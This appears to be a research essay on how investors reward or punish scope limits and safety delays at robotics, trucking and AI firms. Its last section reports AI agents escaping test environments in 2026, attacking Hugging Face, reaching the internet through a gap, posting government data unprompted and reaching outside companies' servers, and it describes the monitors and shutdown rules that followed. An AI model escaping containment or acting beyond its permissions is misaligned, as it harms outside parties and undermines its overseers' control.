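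At Figure's speed, one station would handle 9,600 packages in eight hours. A robot that succeeded 99% of the time would fail on 96 of them, too many for a warehouse to ignore. But if a remote helper could fix each failure in six seconds, as Plus One's crew chiefs do, fixing all 96 would take less than ten minutes. A general-purpose robot could therefore become commercially useful before it worked reliably alone, and its developer might adopt the same human fallback as the specialist firms.

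Specialists can adopt general models too. PRIME-1 beat Ambi's task-specific models because it began with broad training, but it still worked better with images from Ambi's own warehouses. Beard expects general models to become cheap if several companies develop good ones, in which case a company that already supplies the customers can install whichever model is the best value. That could protect Standard Bots, though a model developer with a billion dollars could hire its own sales force.

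General training will probably prove the better technical method, but it is less clear which companies will profit from it. Lachy Groom, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, led an investment round in Standard Bots, so at least one prominent supporter of general models has also put money into the step-by-step approach.

### Possible size and profit

Venture funds have a simple reason to prefer general robots. McCormick and Beard put the world's labor market at about $25 trillion a year. A company that earned a thousandth of that would have revenue of $25 billion, more than twice what Intuitive now earns in a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general robot company has a 5% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and is otherwise worthless. A parcel robot company has an 80% chance of becoming worth $500 million. Their expected values are:

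general robot company: 5% × $1 trillion = $50 billion

parcel robot company: 80% × $500 million = $400 million

An investor who believed these figures could reasonably pay $39 billion for the general company, even with a 19 in 20 chance of failure. The parcel company would be worth about a hundredth as much, despite being far more likely to succeed. This is why limiting what its robots do can make a company less attractive to a venture fund.

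Stock market investors have valued Intuitive very highly even though its robots have no prospect of replacing the surgeon soon. The company was worth $170.7 billion on November 4, 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Surges 5.4%, Adding ~$9 Billion in One Session* (2026). That is more than Waymo's $126 billion in February and over four times Figure's valuation. Intuitive makes a large profit, and its revenue in each of the first three quarters of 2026 was about a fifth higher than a year earlier.

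They are also paying for growth. Intuitive's profit in the first nine months works out to about $2.9 billion a year, so its market value was about 59 times its annual profit, or about 49 times if the settlement charge is left out. Not all public shareholders insist on profits, since Aurora and Kodiak have sold them shares while losing money. The difference in how investors value these companies is clearer relative to revenue. Intuitive's market value was about 15 times its annual revenue, while Skild's valuation was more than 450 times its 2025 revenue.

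A small company with a narrow product may look too limited to a venture fund before it makes enough profit to attract other shareholders. This gives it a reason to promise expansion, whatever it thinks of its present limits. Beard says Standard Bots expects its robots to "do everything one day", so investors can fund its narrow business now and still hope it becomes a general one.

### Robots near people

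Safety is a stronger reason for limits when robots work among people. Beard points out that a humanoid can fall on someone if its power fails, because it needs power to balance. A robot arm bolted to the floor cannot topple, and a factory can put a fence around it. He also argues that wheels are often better than legs in factories and warehouses, which is an engineering reason to avoid humanoids.

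Homes, where McCormick and Beard say Figure has been shifting its attention, are a harder test than package handling. They suggest that a household humanoid should first have to withstand a group of eight-year-olds trying to trip it, without injuring any of them. Success with 99% of packages is little evidence that a robot could do this. A robot that falls once in 10,000 trips up the stairs might look reliable in a demonstration, but if 10,000 homes each had one that made ten trips a day, there would be about ten falls a day.

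Beard sells fixed arms, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. His argument is still sound, and a developer could act on it by keeping its humanoids in fenced work areas until it had evidence that they were safe around children. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion while it was planning to sell robots for homes as well as workplaces. They evidently saw the home as part of the opportunity, despite the greater risk that a robot would hurt someone there.

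## Why some limited-scope firms kept their funding and others did not

The first twelve companies in this table built a product around a scope limit. By December 2026, five of them had closed or been sold, and seven were still operating. The last six aimed at broad markets from the start, and three of those have also given up. The table leaves out Humble Robotics, which is less than a year old, and Polymath Robotics, whose total funding is unclear.

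| Company | Limit | Stated or apparent motive | Money raised | Outcome by December 2026 | Did the limit last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starsky | Remote drivers off the highway, approved stretches of road | Simpler software, office jobs for drivers, safety | $20.3 million | Closed in 2020 | Yes |
| Peloton | Driver in both trucks | Early sales | $78 million by 2017 | Closed in 2021 | No, it planned a driverless second truck |
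| Locomation | Driver leads a two-truck convoy | Early sales | $57 million to $105 million | Sold its assets in 2023 | Yes |
| Phantom Auto | Remote driving | Safety backup, later easier hiring | About $95 million | Closed in 2024 | Yes |
| Fernride | Yards and ports, remote operators | Reliability, cost | €75 million | Sold in 2025, apparently at a loss | Partly, it left the yards for defense work |
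| Gatik | Short fixed routes | Safer and easier roads | $470 million to $500 million | Operating | No |
| Kodiak | Oilfield roads | Driverless customers sooner | More than $300 million since 2024 | Operating | No, highways are next |
| PlusAI | Driver supervises | Early sales | About $620 million by 2021 | Operating, merger pending | No, driverless trucks are due in 2027 |
| Waabi | Highways only, then trucks only | Unclear | About $1 billion | Operating | No |
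| Plus One | Parcels, remote helpers | Reliability | Nearly $100 million | Operating | Yes |
| Ambi | Parcels | Early sales, data | At least $58 million | Operating | Mostly, it added box stacking |
| Intuitive | Surgeon controls every movement | Precision, patient safety | Now lives on its profits | Operating | Yes |
| Aurora | No launch before its safety case | Safety | Roughly $5 billion | Operating | Yes, until the launch |
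| Waymo | One city at a time, freeways late | Safety, at least in part | About $27 billion since 2020 | Operating | Widening in stages |
| Wayve | Supervised driving in private cars at first | Sales to carmakers | About $2.5 billion | Operating | Robotaxi trials planned too |
| Embark | None of note | | More than $430 million | Sold for about $71 million | |
| TuSimple | None of note | | More than $1.6 billion | Gave up trucking | |
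| Cruise | None of note | | More than $10 billion | Lost its funding | |

Three of the five limited-scope firms that failed kept their limits to the end, while the surviving firms Gatik, Kodiak, PlusAI and Waabi have loosened theirs or plan to. Loosening limits may have attracted funding, but the funding may also have come first, because only a company that survives has time to develop a broader product.

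### How a venture fund weighs market size

A venture fund cares about the return on all its investments together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies, and that each stake will be 10% of the company when investors cash out. A narrow company has a 30% chance of being worth $1 billion and is otherwise worthless. A broad one has a 5% chance of being worth $20 billion. The fund's $200 million would on average become:

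20 narrow companies: 20 × 30% × 10% × $1 billion = $600 million

20 broad companies: 20 × 5% × 10% × $20 billion = $2 billion

The average hides a large difference in risk. If the companies succeed or fail independently, the chances are:

| Result for the fund | 20 narrow companies | 20 broad companies |
|---|---|---|
| Loses money | Less than 1% | 36% |
| At least doubles its money | 89% | 64% |
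| At least triples its money | 58% | 64% |
| Makes five times its money or more | 5% | 64% |

A fund should choose the narrow companies if doubling its money is enough, and the broad ones if it needs to triple it, although the broad ones give it more than a one in three chance of losing everything. Even if the fund has greatly overestimated a broad company's chance of success, the broad companies have the higher average return as long as that chance is above 1.5%.

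The number of companies in a fund also matters. With only five, the broad fund would lose everything 77% of the time and the narrow fund 17%. A founder has just one company, and the narrow plan makes it six times as likely to succeed. Founders and investors can therefore disagree about a scope limit even if they agree on all the facts.

The example assumes that both kinds of company cost the same. In practice, investors would bid up the price of the broad ones until the narrow ones became the better buy. A small market should therefore make a company cheap rather than impossible to fund. But a narrow success in the example pays the fund only $100 million, which is half the size of a $200 million fund and a tenth the size of a $1 billion one, so a large fund has little reason to spend its partners' time on it. PitchBook (2026) called a few recent, very large exits "the greatest example of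 the VC power law", the pattern in which a handful of companies produce most of the industry's returns.

Delay is much less damaging than a cap on size. If the fund discounts future money by 20% a year, a two-year delay reduces the expected value of a broad company from $1 billion to:

$1 billion / 1.2² = $694 million

That is still more than twice the narrow company's $300 million value. The delay would have to last about six and a half years before the two companies were worth the same, although the delayed company would also need more cash while it waited. A developer that postpones its launch for safety therefore asks less of a venture fund than a developer that promises never to leave a small market.

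### Waabi and Wayve

Waabi's latest funding is the most direct evidence that investors pay for a product that does more. Raquel Urtasun, who had led Uber's self-driving research, founded the company in Toronto in 2021. Waabi originally planned for its trucks to drive only on highways and hand over to human drivers for local delivery. Logistics companies complained that this added costs and friction, according to Axios' *Self-driving truck company Waabi raises $1B to expand into robotaxis*. Waabi then trained its trucks to drive on surface streets too, which Urtasun said made urban robotaxis possible.

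In January 2026 Waabi announced up to $1 billion in new funding and a plan to put at least 25,000 robotaxis on Uber's network. Khosla Ventures and G2 Venture Partners led a $750 million round, more than two and a half times everything Waabi had raised before. *Waabi raises up to $1 billion and partners with Uber* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Uber promised the other $250 million on condition that the robotaxi work reaches certain milestones, so a quarter of the total was explicitly for the expansion. Uber wants robotaxis for its own business, so its motives differ from those of an ordinary fund. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose venture arm also invested, pointed to the size of the market too, citing the "trillion miles driven globally each year" in Waabi's announcement.

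When Waabi raised $200 million in 2024, its *The next frontier* said the money would help it launch driverless trucks by 2025. It missed that deadline, and in January 2026 its trucks in Texas still had safety drivers. Urtasun told Kahn that Waabi would wait until Volvo had fully validated the truck, and presented this as putting safety before speed. Waabi may have had little choice, since Aurora had to put observers back in its cabs when Paccar asked. Lior Ron, Waabi's chief operating officer, later forecast driverless deployment in early 2027. According to Cole (2026), in *Waabi’s autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas*, the trucks were delivering materials to a data center project in West Texas in December, though it is unclear whether they still carried safety drivers.

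Investors were willing to give Waabi a large sum after a delay that the company attributed to safety, as they had been with Aurora. Both companies promised a very large market at the end of the wait.

Wayve raised $1.2 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $8.6 billion. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, described a market "that spans every vehicle that moves" in The Robot Report's *Wayve raises $1.2B with plans to bring robotaxis to London* (2026). That claim was more believable because Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities in a year without preparing its software for each one. Wayve (2026) said it would start robotaxi trials that year, but one of its main products, supervised driving software planned for private cars from 2027, will keep a human driver. The carmakers Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis all invested, so investors do not reject every product that needs a human fallback.

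Some of the money in the Waabi and Wayve deals was conditional. Asplund's *Booking.com of robotaxi* gives totals of $1.28 billion for Waabi and $2.8 billion for Wayve, but these appear to include Uber's milestone payments. Without those payments, the totals are roughly $1 billion and $2.5 billion.

Market size explains how much companies raised better than it explains which ones survived. Starsky, Peloton and Locomation all targeted long-distance trucking, the same market that attracts investors to Kodiak, and failed. Embark and TuSimple pursued that market with far more money and also failed. Plus One and Ambi are still operating in parcel sorting, a much smaller market.

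### Whether someone still has to be paid

Firms that limit where their vehicles drive, as Gatik and Kodiak do, still get the full saving on wages once nobody has to be on board. Firms that limit how much their vehicles drive themselves lose some of that saving on every trip, however large the market is.

The first products from Peloton and PlusAI both needed a driver in each truck. Locomation's relay needed two people on board, one of them asleep. Each of Phantom's operators could perhaps run two forklifts, and each of Fernride's could run four yard trucks. Customers of all five companies had to pay for new equipment while still paying a good part of the old wages. Four of these companies are gone, and the fifth, PlusAI, agreed to a merger that values it at about a third of what it expected in 2021. Plus One, whose helpers can each look after 20 or more robots, is still in business.

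Limits on where a machine operates are also easier to relax gradually. Gatik could add one road at a time and sell service on each as soon as it was ready, whereas Locomation would have had to develop software for everything its lead driver did before it saved any of the driver's wages.

Intuitive and Wayve do not fit this pattern, because a hospital would need the surgeon anyway and the owner of a private car drives it unpaid. Keeping a person in control is expensive only when the customer hopes to stop paying that person, as freight carriers usually do.

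Investors have been more patient about paying for human operators when they expect the expense to be temporary. Gatik kept someone on board for about six years after starting its Walmart service, and Waabi's investors put in $750 million while its trucks still had safety drivers. Even Waymo uses up more than $5 billion a year, by Asplund's estimate, while its revenue was running at about $355 million a year in February 2026. Its investors are betting on what they think a ride will eventually cost. A company that promised always to keep a human fallback would be asking investors to fund those wages indefinitely.

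Fernride is a harder case. Four trucks per operator would have saved money in the earlier invented example, but Fernride had too few trucks to support its staff. Cruise is also a hard case, because it removed the driver but still needed about one and a half operations staff per car.

### Whether investors can tell which firms are safe

Seltz-Axmacher complained that Starsky's safety work was invisible to investors. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) models what happens when buyers cannot judge quality, using the example of second-hand cars. The seller knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", but the buyer does not, so buyers will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case, nobody can sell a good car, even though some people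 would gladly pay for one.

Truck developers could get into the same situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer is worth $300 million and a careless one, which will probably have a ruinous crash, is worth $100 million. Investors know that half of all developers are careful but cannot tell which half, so they value each at $200 million. To raise $50 million, a careful developer has to sell 25% of its shares instead of 17%. Some careful developers will refuse. If this leaves only one careful developer in every four that are still looking for money, the average value is:

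25% × $300 million + 75% × $100 million = $150 million

The remaining careful developers now have to sell a third of their shares to raise the same $50 million. A developer that gets no reward for safety engineering can also stop doing it and become careless, a danger that the owner of a used car does not face.

Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, described one way to solve this problem. A seller can send a signal, something buyers can observe and good sellers can produce more easily than bad ones. In Spence's example, an employer can infer from a degree that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find it easier to finish. Economists have applied these models to many institutions, especially different types of contracts (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001).

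In the invented example, being recognized as careful raises a developer's value by $200 million over being recognized as careless. A signal separates the two kinds if:

cost to a careful developer < $200 million < cost to a careless developer

Suppose an outside review of a safety case costs a careful developer $20 million, because it has already done most of the work. To pass, a careless developer would have to spend $250 million on engineering that would make it careful, so it doesn't try. But if reviewers accept well-written documents without testing the engineering they describe, both kinds of developer can pass for $20 million, and investors can't use the review to tell them apart.

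So far, safety cases have been weak signals to investors. Kodiak calculates its own readiness score. Gatik had outside organizations review parts of its safety framework. TÜV SÜD's assessment of Fernride was probably the most demanding, yet Fernride's next investment was for a move into defense. None of these gives an investor a simple way to compare two companies.

An insurance premium could be more useful, because an insurer can ask for records that the public cannot see. Kodiak apparently pays ordinary premiums, but these cover its present work, which is mostly at low speed in an oilfield. Insurers also normally pay only up to the policy's limit, so a premium will not fully reflect the risk of a disaster that could bankrupt the developer.

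A permit is not a very clear signal to investors, even though the regulators who grant it have access to information that investors lack. California let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco only two months before the crash that led to the company's collapse. The withdrawal of a permit is a much clearer signal. When California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, the company "temporarily restricted freeway operations" nationwide, according to a spokesperson quoted in Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). But Waymo's investors had already put in their $16 billion by then.

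Crash records are the best evidence in principle, but few companies can afford to collect enough of them. By the 3/n rule, a truck developer needs about 180 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its trucks are safer than average. At $2 a mile (an invented figure), that would cost $360 million, almost 18 times what Starsky raised in total. Starsky could not have paid for this evidence at any stage, however safe its trucks were. Waymo can collect it because it already has the money to run thousands of cars.

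Investors also may not look very closely at safety. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reported that a Waymo car had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and that federal regulators were investigating cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo raised its $16 billion around the same time. Investors may have reasonably concluded that its overall injury record outweighed these incidents. They may also have cared mostly about growth.

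If firms failed mainly because investors could not see how safe they were, the most careful companies should have had the most trouble raising money. The most careful were probably Aurora, Waymo, Gatik, Starsky and Fernride. Three of the five are still operating, and two of those have more money than any limited-scope firm in the table. Akerlof's problem is probably real for small companies with no record to show, but something else must explain most of the failures.

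### The funding cycle

Seltz-Axmacher blamed timing more than anything else for Starsky's end. Investment in autonomy has fluctuated widely. The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from the funding database Crunchbase, in an article that CryptoRank reposted. Those for 2025 and 2026 come from Vidal and Gupta (2026) of S&P Global and include component suppliers, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

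| Period | Investment in self-driving companies | Limited-scope firms in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $12.7 billion | Peloton closes |
| 2022 | $5.9 billion | |
| 2023 | $5.7 billion | Locomation sells its assets |
| 2025 | $10.2 billion | Fernride sells out |
| January 1 to April 28, 2026 | $23.3 billion | A second PlusAI merger fails |

Investment in mobility companies fell in 2019, the year Starsky's funding round failed, but self-driving was an exception. *Mobility Tech*, a PitchBook report (Hussain, 2021), shows it falling 35%, from $68.1 billion in 2018 to $44.3 billion, a smaller drop than in PitchBook's earlier figures. Oliver Wyman, a consulting firm, found that the ten largest investments in connected and self-driving technology came to $4.6 billion in 2019, nearly ten times as much as the year before.

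Aurora and Nuro, which makes delivery robots, received almost a third of that sum within a few days in February. Axios predicted then that many of their competitors could start to decline because the work needed so much capital. Starsky's problem was therefore less a shortage of money for self-driving than its concentration in a few companies. The Next Web (2020) cited PitchBook's finding that much of the venture money had gone to companies developing complete self-driving systems, though interest in specialists was starting to grow.

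By 2021, investors could make money from a company before it had a working business. As Hussain wrote, "successfully exiting no longer necessitates successfully commercializing". The median valuation of late-stage mobility companies more than tripled from a year earlier, to $650 million, while the early-stage median rose only 14%. A limited product that could earn money soon had little advantage, because shareholders were willing to buy into companies that promised more. Peloton closed that year, so a lack of money in the industry cannot explain its failure.

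Funding had dried up by 2023. Mobility Engineering's *The Navigator* (2023) reported that dozens of companies, including Aurora and TuSimple, had lost 80% to 90% or more of their value in a year. FreightWaves' *How soon will we see an autonomous trucking shakeout?* reported that TuSimple was worth less than half the cash it held. Harpinder Singh of Innovation Endeavors, a fund that had backed Gatik, said a valuation that low means investors don't believe the business is viable, so the company cannot raise more. In its report on Embark, FreightWaves explained that investors had shifted their focus to profits as interest rates rose. Locomation and Embark ran into trouble within weeks of each other.

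Phantom Auto may have been the unluckiest. It closed in March 2024. Self-driving start-ups raised less than $800 million in the first four months of that year, then nearly $2.7 billion in roughly the next seven weeks. Most of the later money came in a few big deals, so Phantom might still have got nothing, but it would have had a better chance with enough cash to last a few more months.

Gatik went 33 months between its announced rounds of August 2021 and May 2024, almost the whole slump. It may have raised unannounced money during that time, and its small operating area probably also helped by keeping costs down. Locomation, by contrast, was laying off most of its staff four months after its last reported investment.

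The boom of 2026 has not benefited all firms equally. Vidal and Gupta counted 54 deals in just under four months, about the same monthly rate as in 2025, so nearly all of the growth came from larger deals. Waymo alone accounted for $16 billion of the $23.3 billion. Elizabeth Todd, a private equity lawyer they interviewed, called it a "winner takes most" market in which investors want an exit within five to ten years. The pattern was similar among American start-ups of all kinds, which raised a record $412.7 billion in the first half of the year, over 81% of it in deals of $100 million or more (Axios, 2026). PlusAI blamed market conditions when its merger failed that April, but investment in its industry was at its highest for at least ten years.

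Timing therefore helps explain when Locomation, Phantom and Embark failed, but not why Peloton closed during one boom, Fernride ran out of money while investment was recovering, or PlusAI has struggled during another boom.

### Which explanation fits best

An explanation based on unit costs fits the most cases. Six of the twelve limited products were meant to have a person control or supervise the machine for at least a tenth of its work: those of Peloton, Locomation, Phantom, Fernride, PlusAI and Intuitive. Four of these six companies failed, compared with only Starsky among the other six. The need for a person therefore matches the outcome in nine of the twelve cases, with Intuitive, PlusAI and Starsky as the exceptions.

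This could easily be a coincidence. If exactly five of the twelve were going to fail whatever they sold, there are 792 possible sets of five. In 96 of those, at least four of the failures belong to the group that relied more on people:

96 / 792 = 12%

The result also depends heavily on how one classifies Starsky, so it is not very secure. The company planned to have 10 to 30 trucks per remote driver, which puts it in the group that needed little human work. But on its Florida trip in 2017, remote guidance covered a seventh of the distance, about the same share of the work that Fernride left to its operators. If Starsky moves to the other group, all five failures are in that group and the chance of a coincidence drops to 21 / 792, or 3%. A dividing line that fits is also easier to find after seeing which companies failed.

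The explanations also overlap. A permanent wage cost reduces profit margins, and so reduces what the company could be worth even in an enormous market. Investors who turned down Locomation because of its size and those who turned it down because of its costs might have been making the same calculation.

Most accounts of the failures come from people who had a reason to defend themselves. At Starsky, Seltz-Axmacher stressed that investors were indifferent to safety, while Paul Schlegel, who ran the trucks, stressed to Overdrive that investors disliked asset-heavy businesses. Neither man blamed his own work, though both may be right about investors.

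Founders of surviving companies have the opposite temptation, to describe luck as strategy. Urtasun told Kahn that robotaxis were not a change of direction for Waabi, although Waabi had developed the street driving that made them possible because customers complained. According to Dina, Gautam Narang said Gatik's new investors usually come in once "the business is proven out", but he would not say whether Gatik makes a profit. If the money from Gatik's previous round had run out in 2023, its short routes might now look like a mistake.

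The most serious weakness of this evidence is that hardly any of these limits were mainly safety measures. Locomation kept its lead driver to get a product to market sooner, and Kodiak went to the oilfield when it was short of cash. Their histories are evidence about narrow products, and only indirectly about caution. The decisions with the strongest safety motive were delays with a condition attached. For example, Aurora refused to launch before it had finished its safety case, Gatik kept observers on board, and Waymo waited a long time before taking passengers onto freeways. All three companies kept their investors. However, only a fairly well-funded company gets as far as deciding when to remove its last driver, so those that ran out of money earlier never had the chance to show the same restraint.

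## AI developers that paused or withheld models, and how investors responded

Aurora, Gatik and Waymo could afford their delays because investors had already given them a lot of money. Anthropic and OpenAI had far more money when they started holding back some of their work in 2026. Both also sell some of the world's most capable AI models, so their investors may have backed them for reasons unrelated to restraint.

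A developer's losses from capability restraint depend on what it holds back. If it never trains a model, it loses all the model's potential benefits, including help with the developer's own research. A pause only postpones those benefits. If the developer keeps a finished model internal, it gives up sales, but its staff can still use the model. Delaying a release postpones sales, and restricting access preserves some of them.

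| 2026 | Developer | What it held back | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | Use by selected organizations |
| July and August | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, its largest planned training run, some work on its Astra model | Smaller training runs, work that met stricter security rules |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | ChatGPT and sales to developers |
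| November to at least January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | Sales of existing models |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company would need at each. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said this system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic's promise covered training as well as launches, whereas Aurora promised only to delay a launch until it finished its safety case.

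Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which include a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, from its recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it led the race and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant, though Anthropic would judge both conditions itself.

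Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that it acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but many people outside the company had understood the pause as a firm promise. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. By July 8 the policy had reached version 3.4.

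Anthropic's explanation is direct evidence that its managers thought an unconditional promise would put the company at a disadvantage, but not that investors had asked for the change. No investor seems to have asked for it publicly.

### Restricted access and the price of Anthropic's shares before it listed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would not release Mythos Preview generally. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Safety was a plausible motive, because many other customers would have paid for the model. But Anthropic kept selling other strong models to the public. In November it introduced a new Mythos model together with Claude Fable 5.2, which is among the strongest models anyone can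 buy.

Anthropic was still a private company in April, so the evidence of investors' response has to come from its funding rounds. The February figures below are from Anthropic's own announcement of its Series G, and the later ones are from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an article on an investment website.

| | Series G, February 2026 | Series H |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $380 billion | $965 billion |
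| Annual rate of revenue | $14 billion | $47 billion, stated in May |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 27 | 20.5 |

The valuation grew 2.5-fold while revenue grew 3.4-fold, so investors were paying less for each dollar of sales. The growth in sales is more than enough to explain the higher valuation. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause and restricted Mythos between the two rounds, so these figures don't show the separate effect of either decision. Even if investors cared about both, the effects could have canceled out.

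Anthropic lost the federal government as a customer in February 2026, when the Trump administration told agencies to stop using its models because the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government in court. Its main defense contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.4% of the $47 billion annual revenue rate it reported in May. Losing a contract that size could have ruined Starsky or Locomation, but Anthropic was large enough to absorb the loss.

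### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed each kind of work once it had found a safe way to do it.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, required stronger protection for a model at that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said in a statement that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack.

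OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while its researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Many tasks involving Astra also had to wait for more secure systems, although OpenAI moved safety work to those systems first.

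OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It put a number on only one part of this. Its new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, and this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. If OpenAI had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored all of it, the share left for useful work would be:

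1 / (1 + 0.20) = 83%

The real loss is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything in this way. OpenAI's shareholders will bear this cost unless the company raises its prices to cover it. The cost of the delay is harder to estimate because OpenAI had not said when its largest training run would resume, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported.

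By September 1 OpenAI had enough evidence to classify Astra as critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards, and a later version of Astra is now one of the strongest public models. The restraint was a conditional delay, much like Aurora's postponed launch.

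### The September pause and the new review rules

On September 20 an OpenAI agent assigned to search for information found a gap in its training environment's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026) reported that the incident exposed users' images.

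On September 25, OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models and disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. In one case, the agents found information that was already public and posted it elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company later said the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

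This pause was broader than the one in August, which covered only some reinforcement learning. It covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by the newest models. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped, and planned to start a new one. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, so OpenAI gave up research time but didn't have to turn away existing customers.

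The company later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage but gave no figure, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so it had no daily share price to compare before and after either pause. Microsoft and SoftBank own large stakes in OpenAI, but their share prices also depend on many other businesses. No published funding terms, investor statement or count of lost customers isolates the effect of either pause.

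On September 28 OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any developer continued a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because a new model can have abilities its developers did not foresee. Hazards are easier to list for trucks on a fixed route, because the operator knows which junctions they will cross.

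New rules followed on November 18 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before each move to a wider group of users. Frontier training must run without a live internet connection. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

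Following these rules will delay OpenAI whenever a model fails a review. But OpenAI carries out the reviews itself and can change the rules. Investors have as much trouble judging them from outside as they had with Kodiak's readiness score.

Anthropic also had security failures that summer. After reviewing more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had escaped test environments run by outside partners and reached real companies' servers. Two of the companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training. Such a transfer takes staff away from products that could bring in revenue, but Anthropic did not publish an estimate of the lost sales.

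### Models kept inside the companies

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently.

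OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that never sells its best model can still use it to write code and design experiments, which may bring the next model sooner. Customers and rivals would see the company holding back while its research sped up. Withholding the model would protect the public from misuse, but the model could still escape.

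Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in their first week of trading, the same week the Axios report appeared. Worried investors might have sold because of the report, but newly listed shares often fluctuate, and nobody has isolated the report's effect. That effect would also be hard to interpret, because investors learned from the report both that releases might slow and that the unreleased models were very powerful.

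### What Anthropic's shareholders bought

Anthropic listed on November 19 after selling 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the new shareholders bought slightly more than 5% of it. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which raised the company's value to roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

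Anthropic's investors were buying part of a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explained that Anthropic has to balance shareholders' interests with the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". This gives the directors a legal reason to accept lower profits to avoid a danger. It does not oblige them to stop training at any particular point, and no formula sets how much profit they may give up.

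Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5. The unknowns included whether the founders would control the votes and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, would keep its status. PitchBook evidently thought governance could affect the price, but its score covered control of the company, not the company's willingness to withhold a model.

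In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treated rogue models as an investment risk that could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and a loss of trust among business customers. A pause also slows deployments, but it might prevent lawsuits and preserve customers' trust. An investor who cares only about money could therefore support some restraint, particularly at a company whose brand depends heavily on safety.

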